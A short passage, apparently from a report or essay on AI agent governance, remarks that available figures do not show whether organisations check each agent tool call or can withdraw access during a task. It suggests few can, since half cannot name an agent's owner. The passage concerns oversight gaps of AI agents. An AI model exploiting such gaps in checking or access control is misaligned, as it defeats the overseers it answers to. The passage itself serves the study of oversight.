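None of these figures measures how many organisations check each tool call or can withdraw access during a task. If half of them can't name who owns an agent, probably few can do either.
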